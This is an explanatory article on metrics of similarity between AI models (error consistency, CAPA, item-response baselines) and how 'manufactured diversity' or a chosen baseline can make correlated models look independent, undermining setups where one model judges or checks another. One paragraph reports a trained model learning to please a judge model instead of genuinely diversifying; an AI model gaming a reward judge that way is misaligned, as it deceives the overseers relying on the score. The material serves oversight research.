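# Manufactured diversity: how AI model similarity metrics can be gamed, and which resist

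## What model similarity metrics measure and how they can be gamed

A model similarity metric measures how alike two AI models behave. To compute one, a researcher usually gives both models the same questions and counts how often both are right or both are wrong. People want to measure this because they increasingly use models together, for example by having several vote on an answer or having one check another's work. A second model is worth adding only if it does not repeat the first one's failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses the term "nominal redundancy" for a reviewer with the same weaknesses as the model under review, because it adds a component without adding a line of defence.

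Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Each question has three wrong options, so when both are wrong, two models that err at random would pick the same option a third of the time. The actual average was about 60%. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

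Product names are a poor guide to whether two models are related. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Kimi confirmed the connection in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Cursor had trained the model much further, and Composer 2's benchmark results differ from Kimi's, but a buyer who paired the two as independent checkers would have been wrong to assume they had separate origins.

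Overlap in models' mistakes is most clearly a problem when one model grades another, because a judge tends to mark a mistake correct if it would have made the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The link weakened but remained when the study controlled for the graded models' actual accuracy.

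### The two-by-two table

Most of the metrics start from a table that sorts N questions by whether each of two models answers correctly. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) used this table to compare ten measures of diversity.

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | a | b |
| Model 1 wrong | c | d |

The disagreement rate is (b + c)/N, the share of questions on which exactly one model is correct. The joint error rate is d/N, the share on which both are wrong; some papers call it "double-fault" or "co-failure". The correlation of errors is

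(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

which is 1 when the two models fail on exactly the same questions and 0 when knowing that one fails says nothing about the other. That second condition is what independence means, always relative to some baseline for how unrelated models would behave.

The three pairs below are illustrative and come from no source. Each pair answers 100 questions.

| Pair | a | b | c | d | Accuracies | Disagreement rate | Joint error rate | Correlation of errors |
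|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 60 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70%, 70% | 20% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Independent | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 70%, 70% | 42% | 9% | 0.00 |
| Overlapping, model 2 made worse | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 70%, 50% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 |

In the independent pair, model 2 fails on 30% of questions whether model 1 is right or wrong. In the overlapping pair, it fails on 14% of the questions model 1 gets right and 67% of those it gets wrong. The last row starts from the overlapping pair and makes model 2 fail on 20 more questions that both models had answered correctly. The disagreement rate doubles and the correlation falls by more than half, but both models still fail on the same 20 questions.

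An exact identity explains how this can happen. Model 1 makes c + d errors and model 2 makes b + d, so their average error rate is (b + c + 2d)/2N, or

average error = joint error rate + ½ × disagreement rate.

If average accuracy stays fixed, every increase of two percentage points in disagreement means one percentage point less joint error, so disagreement is a reliable guide to shared failure. If accuracy can change, disagreement can rise either because the models share fewer errors or because one of them has become worse, and the disagreement rate alone does not distinguish the two.

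Across a mixed pool of models, the raw disagreement rate largely measures how weak the models are. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) formed every group of two, three or four from 30 language models and scored them on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. In groups of three, the best member's accuracy and the average accuracy together accounted for 92% of the variation in how groups ranked on disagreement. Groups with more disagreement also did worse, relative to their best member, when they voted (a rank correlation of −0.67). After Kim controlled for accuracy, this correlation became +0.29, though that positive figure depended on which models were in the pool. The correlation for joint error stayed negative, at −0.45 before the control and −0.43 after.

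Pairwise figures also do not determine how accurate a majority vote among three or more models will be. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with three classifiers, each right on 18 of 30 items. Their errors are slightly negatively correlated on average, which should make the vote more accurate than if the errors were independent, and the all-wrong rate (the share of items on which every member fails) is zero. Yet the majority vote gets only 17 items right, one fewer than any single member, because exactly two of the three are wrong on the other 13.

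### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the relationship between a goal and its proxy to break down, and distinguishes four ways this happens. For similarity metrics, the goal is models whose failures do not coincide, and the proxy is the metric's score.

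Noise alone can cause the regressional variant. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest score also selects for a large error. As an invented example, suppose that 30 models form 435 pairs, that every pair has a true disagreement rate of 20%, and that a developer measures each pair on 100 questions. If the pairs' scores are treated as independent, the most "diverse" pair will show a rate of about 32%, but only about 20% on fresh questions. Kim found a related effect with accuracy. A vote of three models beat the group's strongest member in 10% of groups when Kim used the same questions to identify that member and test the vote, and in 19% with separate questions, presumably because part of the strongest member's lead had been luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

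In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A model that is wrong on every question is useless as a check, yet it disagrees 70% of the time with a partner that is right on 70% of them, far above the 42% for the independent pair in the table. Neural-network ensembles provide a less artificial case. Encouraging members to disagree helped when the models were small and weak, but *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles of larger networks and found that the opposite was often true. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) explains that penalising agreement affects all predictions, including correct ones, so members lose accuracy. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are also harder to foresee than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as the optimisation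 grows stronger.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric without affecting the goal it is meant to track, as when a teacher alters students' grades without changing what they have learned. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately to test common diversity scores for mathematical solutions. They made light rewrites, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0. These were enough to make two solutions that used the same approach score as more different than two that used different approaches.

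The adversarial variant involves a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the case where the person in charge creates those aims through an incentive, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. Lee and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they rewarded a model in training whenever a judge model rated its solutions as diverse in approach. The judge agreed well with human labels when used only for evaluation, but it failed as a source of reward because the trained model learned to satisfy the judge's particular preferences without broadening its approaches.

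*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Rewording an answer is probably an example of the weak form, at least if the wording does not affect correctness, while adding errors to raise disagreement is an example of the strong form.

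### Four routes to manufactured diversity

Manufactured diversity is measured difference between models that somebody or something produces without making their failures more independent. There are four main routes to it:

- injected randomness, where a developer adds noise to a model's answers or samples them more randomly, so that two copies stop matching;
- changed style, where a model words or formats its answers differently but makes the same mistakes;
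- prompt wrappers, where a prompt or program around an existing model alters its outputs and leaves the model itself alone;
- disagreement placed on easy questions, where the second model fails on questions that the first answers correctly, as in the last row of the numerical table.

A new prompt may change which questions a model fails on, in which case the difference is real. The term "manufactured diversity" applies only when the models' shared failures remain unchanged.

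Copies of a single model can give different answers even when nobody is trying to make them look different. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) measured the effect on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. An 8-bit copy scored 49.5% and a 6-bit copy of the same weights scored 49.8%, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. Even the 8-bit copy and the 16-bit original differed on 5.0%. These figures include questions where the two copies gave different wrong answers, so they are not disagreement rates as defined above.

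A model's outputs can differ between runs even when its weights haven't changed. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), one untrained model received the same prompt twice with sampling randomness turned off. The two responses matched for 1,523 characters, then diverged and reached different final answers. The server had grouped the requests differently, which changed the order in which it added numbers. This produced a tiny rounding difference that changed which of two nearly tied words the model chose. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found inconsistency when it repeated the same grading tasks with two OpenAI models. Their verdicts flipped at rates of 13.3% and 13.9% under ordinary random sampling, and at 2.8% and 7.9% with randomness set to zero.

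Testers can correct for accidental inflation of this kind by running each model twice, measuring how often its two sets of answers match, and discounting the difference between models accordingly. Deliberate gaming is harder to correct for because the maker can adapt to the test. For example, a maker who knows that testers check for random flips can train a model to differ consistently on questions that do not matter.

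### Four views on what to measure

Researchers disagree about how to measure independence between models. Goel and colleagues measure agreement beyond what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would show by chance. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reply that "unrelated" has no fixed meaning. When they adjusted the baseline for differences in question difficulty, much of the excess agreement reported in earlier studies shrank, and some of it reversed. A third approach measures only joint failures and the errors that a second model corrects. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) takes this approach, targeting the joint error of accurate predictors rather than their agreement. Tieman and Markou compare patterns in the text that models write instead of their answers, on the theory that similar writing processes will fail in similar places.

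Similarity metrics differ in how they treat certain cases. If two models give different wrong answers to the same question, a metric based only on correctness counts a shared failure, while one that compares the chosen answers counts a disagreement. If both models fail a question that nearly every model fails, it is unclear whether they share a weakness or the question is simply hard. When a second model adds errors on questions the first gets right, a chance-adjusted score falls but the joint error rate stays the same. Someone also has to decide whether one model run under two different prompts counts as one system or two.

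## The view that shared errors beyond chance measure dependence

Two accurate models agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two unrelated models that are each right half the time match on only 50%. Ranking by raw agreement would make the accurate pair look more alike, even though the models in both pairs are unrelated. Supporters of chance-adjusted measures therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and treat only the remainder as a sign of dependence. Their case is strong when the two models are about equally accurate, but much weaker otherwise.

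### Error consistency

The measure comes from vision research. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) asked whether image-recognition networks work the way people do. Comparing accuracy could not answer this, because two systems can reach the same score by different methods. The researchers reasoned that systems with the same method should fail on the same images. To test this, they adapted Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic that social scientists use to check whether two people rate things alike.

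The calculation starts by marking every answer right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models get the same mark, which is (a + d)/N in the two-by-two table. The expected agreement is what two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would show:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency, written κ, is then

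κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The numerator is agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is what that excess would be if the models matched on every question. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, 1 means they match every time, and a negative score means they match less often than chance predicts.

For the overlapping pair in the earlier table, observed agreement is 80% and expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%, so κ is 0.22/0.42, or 0.52. For the independent pair, observed and expected agreement are both 58%, so κ is 0. These values match the error correlations in the table because κ equals the correlation when two models have the same accuracy. When accuracies differ, κ is somewhat closer to zero than the correlation.

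Geirhos and colleagues cautioned that a high score does not prove two models share a method. Matching errors are necessary for a shared method but not sufficient, since two sorting programs can return the same list by different procedures. This distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a second model as a check, because shared failures weaken the check whatever their cause. Among the networks the study compared, the highest score, 0.79, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different design families and have 121 and 18 layers. Geirhos and colleagues warned that combining such networks might help less than people hoped.

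### What a score means, and how noisy it is

A κ of 0.52 has no obvious meaning by itself. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, supply one. Suppose that on each question model 2 copies model 1's result with probability q, and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy as model 1. The two then match on every copied question and, by chance, on some of the others:

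observed = q + (1 − q) × expected.

Substituting this into the formula for κ gives κ = q. The overlapping pair therefore behaves as if one model had copied from the other 52% of its results, meaning the marks of right or wrong. Shared training data could produce the same table without any copying.

Equal accuracy also ties the score directly to shared failure. If both models have accuracy p, a little algebra (not in the paper) gives

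joint error rate = (1 − p)² + κ × p(1 − p).

For the overlapping pair this is 9% + 0.52 × 21%, or 20%, as in the table. The best reason to trust the measure is that, as long as both accuracies stay at p, lowering κ always lowers the share of questions on which both models fail.

The estimates are noisy, however. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs with a true κ of 0.5 and found that with 400 questions the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, so a measured 0.5 could easily reflect a true value of 0.4 or 0.6. The interval is wider when the models are very accurate, because there are few errors to compare. If only one model gets everything right, κ is 0 however many errors the other makes. If both do, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 questions and models with accuracies of around 75%, and no higher than 90%.

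They also reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 vision networks with human observers, which had reported κ without intervals. People were still more consistent with one another than with the networks. But each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the order of adjacent networks could have been due to chance.

### CAPA

Error consistency uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Suppose two models are right on the same half of a set of four-option questions and always choose different wrong options from each other on the other half. Their κ is 1, yet anyone comparing their answers would see that at least one model was wrong on every question they both failed. The comparison would not show this if they had chosen the same wrong option.

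Goel and colleagues designed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to adjust for accuracy, count different wrong answers as disagreement, and use the probabilities a model gives to the options instead of only its top choice. Error consistency and the correlation of errors only adjust for accuracy. Standard measures of the distance between probability distributions do the other two, but they make two accurate models look alike simply because both put most of their probability on the right answer.

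CAPA keeps the formula for κ and changes both of its terms. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds up these products over all the options. The observed agreement is the average of that sum over all questions. It is the rate at which the models would match if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

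expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and k is the number of options in a question. The last factor reflects an assumption that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Then

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the probabilities are not available, a tester can give probability 1 to each model's chosen answer. With two options per question, this version is identical to error consistency because each question has only one wrong answer. In the four-option example above, the observed agreement is 50% and the expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or 33%, which gives a CAPA of 0.25, compared with a κ of 1. For questions with free-form answers, Goel and colleagues drop the second term of the expected agreement because two independent models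 would almost never give the same wrong answer.

Using probabilities is easiest to justify when a model's top options are nearly tied. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% is nearly identical to one that gives them 51% and 49%, though their top answers differ. Goel and colleagues also give an example with two questions, each with two options. Model 1 gives the first option 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, while model 2 gives it 70% and 60%. The first option is correct on the first question and wrong on the second. Both models are therefore right on the first question and wrong on the second, and κ is 1. CAPA's observed agreement is 0.61 and its expected agreement is about 0.51, so CAPA is only 0.21. Goel and colleagues consider the lower figure more accurate because the models differ in confidence. That is debatable if the user only ever sees the top answer. Using probabilities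 also means that an uncertain model scores below 1 even against an exact copy of itself, so anyone who flattens a model's probabilities can lower its score.

### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues use a simpler statistic: of the questions both models get wrong, the share on which they choose the same wrong option. This excludes every question that either model gets right, so two accurate models don't score as more similar just because they share many correct answers.

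Their result on a second leaderboard was more striking than the 60% on HELM. They examined 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where most questions have ten options and random errors would coincide 12.7% of the time. The models' errors coincided 42.3% of the time on average, and every pair of models was above the random rate.

This statistic is narrower than κ: it measures whether two models fail in the same way when both fail, but not how often both fail. The pair from Google and Writer that matched almost perfectly on HELM were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, which makes the match alarming. A pair that matched just as closely but failed together on only 1% of questions would get the same score, but would be much less of a problem.

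The random baseline also tends to overstate dependence. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and models can favour certain positions in the list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for the second problem by comparing the matches with a shuffled baseline that keeps each model's distribution of wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models still appeared to share some of their confident errors on 46 graduate-level science questions. The samples were tiny, though. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models failed, and its result was not statistically significant.

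The choice between CAPA and a statistic based on wrong answers may not matter much for ranking pairs of models. Tieman and Markou compared CAPA with the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer on questions that at least one of them fails. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.62 to 0.96 before correcting for chance and from 0.87 to 0.98 afterward.

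### More capable models share more errors

Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They took 130 models' answers to two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks), and sorted the models into five bands by accuracy. They then calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same band. The average rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

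The design rules out some simple explanations, because comparing models within a band keeps their accuracies close and leaving out models by the same developer removes obviously related models. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Similarity rose more steeply among models further trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers used similar data for that training. Error consistency also showed the trend, but Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, stayed flat and varied widely.

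Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a regression over all pairs of models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of identical wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. But the predicted rate was still about 40% for an otherwise average pair with neither in common. On HELM, raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of a shared developer. Buying models from two companies therefore gives less protection against shared errors than it seems to, especially if both models are accurate.

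Chance-adjusted similarity also predicts how highly a judge model scores another model's answers. In the experiment with nine judges, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and a judge's scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

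In a second test, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two had been less similar before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 when they controlled for the gap in accuracy between the two models, so much of the apparent effect of similarity was associated with that gap. They also note that they have not shown causation, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

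The models in these studies are now old, but recent ones fit the pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each pick the better of two responses in 400 comparisons. The three judges were between 91% and 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each judge is wrong on 8% of comparisons, two independent judges would both be wrong on about 0.6%, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. Five small open models, with an average accuracy of 66%, had an error correlation of only 0.20. The 0.56 figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.68, as expected when each judge makes only about 30 errors.

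Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. This number describes how much statistical evidence the votes contain, and it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with the five small models, the effective number was 3.8, but the group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

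### Unequal accuracy caps the score

Two models with different accuracies cannot match on every question, because the weaker one must fail on some that the stronger one gets right. Geirhos and colleagues note that observed agreement can be at most 1 minus the gap in accuracy. This limits how high κ can go, and the limit can be surprisingly low.

Suppose one model is right on 90 of 100 questions and another on 60, and the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger. Both are right on 60 questions, both are wrong on 10, and only the stronger is right on the other 30. Observed agreement is 70% and expected agreement is 0.54 + 0.04 = 58%, so κ is 0.12/0.42, or 0.29. That looks like weak dependence, yet the weaker model can't catch any of the stronger model's errors because it makes all of them too.

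The table below extends this example, which is invented for illustration. In every case, the stronger model is 90% accurate and the weaker model repeats all of the stronger model's errors.

| Accuracy of weaker model | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Error consistency | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 82% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 80% | 90% | 74% | 0.62 | 10% |
| 70% | 80% | 66% | 0.41 | 10% |
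| 60% | 70% | 58% | 0.29 | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.20 | 10% |

The other chance-adjusted measures have the same problem. In the 60% row, the correlation of errors is 0.41. CAPA is 0.33 if the questions have four options and the models always choose the same wrong one. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a ceiling on κ that depends only on the gap in accuracy, d:

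maximum κ = (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

The highest possible value for an accuracy gap of 30 points is 0.45, which a pair can reach only if its accuracies are 65% and 35%. For a pair at 90% and 60%, the maximum is 0.29, as shown in the table.

The copying interpretation also becomes ambiguous when accuracies differ. Klein and colleagues show that κ is then the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on which model is the copier. By their formula, the example's κ of 0.29 could mean that the weaker model copied two thirds of the stronger one's results and was wrong on everything else, or that the stronger model copied a quarter of the weaker one's results and was right on everything else.

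This problem affects published results, including some in the study that introduced the measure. For images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues reported an average κ of 0.33 between pairs of people but only 0.07 between people and the network ResNet-50. People were right on about 78% of these images and the network on 18%. If those are the accuracies behind the scores, the highest possible κ between a typical person and the network was about 0.12. The network may still process images differently from people, but a score of 0.07 is much weaker evidence of that when the maximum is about 0.12 rather than 1.

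Even Goel and colleagues overlook the ceiling in one illustration. To explain why the baseline should use each model's own accuracy, they imagine two models that answer two-option questions with 20% and 80% accuracy and agree on half of the questions. Two models with those accuracies can agree on at most 40% of the questions.

The simplest remedy is to compare models of similar accuracy, as Goel and colleagues did with their bands. Where that is impossible, a tester can choose questions that the reference model gets right half the time. Klein and colleagues show that κ then equals the share of results copied from that model, whatever the other model's accuracy. But a company deciding whether a cheap model can check an expensive one cares about the questions it faces, and the two models will rarely be equally good at those. Qian and colleagues use a network's internal activity, rather than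 marks of right and wrong, to measure how strongly it leans towards one category, but this requires access that buyers of commercial models do not have.

Another option is to report the highest κ that the two accuracies allow. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) gives a formula for this maximum and proposes rescaling the score by it. In the example, κ and its maximum are both 0.29, so the rescaled score is 1, which correctly reflects that the weaker model repeats every error of the stronger one.

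The maximum possible correlation can also show that a low score is real. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open models. With average accuracies of 89% and 66%, the correlation could have reached about 0.49, so the gap in accuracy does not explain the low figure.

Rescaling has limits, though. Dividing by 0.29 makes the confidence interval three and a half times as wide. A rescaled score can also fall when nothing useful has changed. In the earlier table, making one model of the overlapping pair worse reduced κ from 0.52 to 0.20. The maximum κ for the new accuracies is 0.60, so the rescaled score is 0.33, still well below 0.52 although the shared failures are unchanged.

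The joint error rate does not have this weakness, since it stays at 10% in every row of the table above. Reporting it beside κ takes no extra work. From the joint error rate and the two accuracies, a reader can reconstruct the two-by-two table and work out κ, its maximum and the number of errors that the second model corrects. The joint error rate cannot replace the adjustment for chance, because two independent models that are each wrong on half of all questions will still fail together on a quarter of them.

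## The view that independence depends on the chosen baseline

Error consistency and CAPA both assume that an unrelated model would be equally likely to fail on any question. Real questions differ in difficulty, and this alone makes models fail together, because almost all models get the easiest questions right and the hardest wrong. Jo and colleagues conclude that agreement is excessive only relative to the analyst's choice of a null model, which is the assumed picture of how independent models behave, and of the population of models and questions used to fit it. Software engineers worked out the role of difficulty in the 1980s, when they faced the same problem with programs written by people.

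### Why separately written programs fail together

N-version programming is a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program without communicating, and the versions vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together once in a million runs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that joint failures should be more common than that even if the teams work separately.

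Their model starts from all the programmers who might have done the job. For each input, let θ be the share of them whose program would fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee call this share the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it difficulty. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

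The first term is the rate at which the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The formula also applies to AI models that answer questions. In an invented example, two models each fail 2% of the time on half of the questions and 38% on the other half. Each fails 20% of the time on average, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 4% of questions. The actual rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.38², or 7.2%, and the extra 3.2 points are the variance in the failure rate across questions. If one model fails, the question probably came from the hard half, so the chance that the other fails too rises from 20% to 36%. Error consistency for this pair is 0.20. But for someone who knows which half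 a question came from, one model's result gives no information about the other's.

Uneven difficulty among inputs can remove most of the benefit of voting. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, where no single input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a vote of five would fail over 100,000 times less often than a single program. With the uneven difficulty they assumed, it would fail only about 100 times less often, and getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs instead of five.

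Difficulty in this sense also depends on who is doing the work. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a different way of developing the programs would give each input a different θ. For two programs from different methods, A and B, the formula becomes

joint failure rate = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

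The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, if the first model's hard half were the second model's easy half, both would fail on only 0.02 × 0.38, or about 0.8%, of questions. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Still, the possibility means that a "hard" question may be hard only for models built in a certain way.

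### Item response theory

To include difficulty in the null model, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. The version they use gives each model one number for ability and each question two numbers, a and d. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

Φ(a × ability + d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Easier questions have a higher d. The value of a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has an 84% chance on a question with d = 0 and a 16% chance on one with d = −2. Once these numbers are fixed, the null model treats the models' answers as independent.

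The analyst estimates all the numbers from the models' results, then scores each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Subtracting the predicted probability of a right answer from the score gives the residual. A model that fails a question it had an 84% chance of getting right has a residual of −0.84. If its chance was 16%, the residual is only −0.16. The excess correlation between two models is the correlation of their residuals across all questions. A shared failure therefore adds a lot to the excess correlation when most models get the question right, but little when nearly all models fail it.

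### What happens when the null model includes difficulty

In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied four baselines to the results of 72 models on HELM and 451 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Three of the baselines ignored difficulty: the one used by Kim and colleagues, the one in CAPA, and a version of item response theory that treats all questions as equally hard. All three showed widespread positive correlation between models. The fourth, full item response theory, showed far less, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counted as a hard item. Using whole questions as items gave much the same result.

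Part of this drop is close to automatic. The analyst estimates each question's difficulty from the same models whose dependence is being tested. If those models do worse on a question than the null model predicts, the fit raises the question's estimated difficulty until the residuals roughly cancel. Algebra not in the paper shows that when the residuals on every question add up to zero, the average correlation among m models is about −1/(m − 1), or −0.014 for 72 models. A weakness that all 72 models shared equally would therefore count as difficulty, whatever its cause. The method can find pairs that agree more than the rest of the population, but it can barely detect excess agreement across the whole population.

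In the second experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the full item response model and varied the population. They trained 57 simple classifiers to predict from census-type data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should make similar errors. When the population contained only the forests, the estimated correlations between them were little more than noise. The fit had classed many cases as very easy or very hard based only on how the forests performed. Correlation among the forests emerged as the researchers added two logistic regressions, 15 neural networks and finally 25 artificial models that were right or wrong at random.

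OpenAI's models on HELM followed the same pattern. They appeared unrelated when analysed alone, but their correlation rose as models from other companies were added to the population. Variety helps, according to an accompanying theorem, because if the models or questions are too alike, many sets of abilities and difficulties fit the results almost equally well, and each set implies a different amount of excess correlation.

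Difficulty-adjusted baselines can still detect close relatives in a varied population. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested 24 models from ten families on 500 general-knowledge questions, using a null model that gave each LLM a single level of skill. The largest departure from this null came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose option A in 81% of its replies. Ali then reordered the options and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements.

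A borderline excess remained, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the null model. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in any of 24 attempts at removing the same number of other models at random. The two pairs, of 276, with the highest residual correlations each consisted of successive releases of the same model. The finding is fragile, since dropping questions with unreadable replies also eliminated the excess, but the ranking of pairs is what one would hope for from a measure of shared origin.

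### A rich enough null model explains away any dependence

An analyst who has accounted for question difficulty could go further and give each model separate abilities in mathematics and reading, then in algebra and geometry, and so on. Jo and colleagues prove that this process has no natural stopping point, because for any pattern of shared successes and failures, however strong, there is a null model under which the AI models are independent.

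The proof starts by giving every question a hidden label that lists exactly which models will get it right. Anyone who knows the label already knows every result, so learning that one model failed adds nothing about the others. Relative to this null model, even perfect copies are independent. Philosophers of causation had an earlier version of the result. Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, credits it to a 1981 paper he wrote with Mario Zanotti on when a hidden common cause can account for a set of correlations.

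Realistic null models gradually approach such a label, though nobody would propose it as a serious baseline. A second theorem shows that, for any series of increasingly flexible null models that fit the data better and better, the leftover covariance between any two AI models shrinks to zero. Jo and colleagues saw this happen on both leaderboards when they raised the number of abilities per model from one to 64. The results alone therefore cannot settle which baseline is right, and the analyst has to decide which reasons for agreement do not count against independence.

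### Gaming the baseline

Jo and colleagues are concerned with honest analysts who reach different conclusions. Their results also imply, though they do not say so, that someone who wants a particular answer could get it by choosing the null model or the population. A company that wanted its models to look unrelated could analyse them without any outside models, as in the first stage of the OpenAI comparison, or add abilities to the null model until the correlation disappeared.

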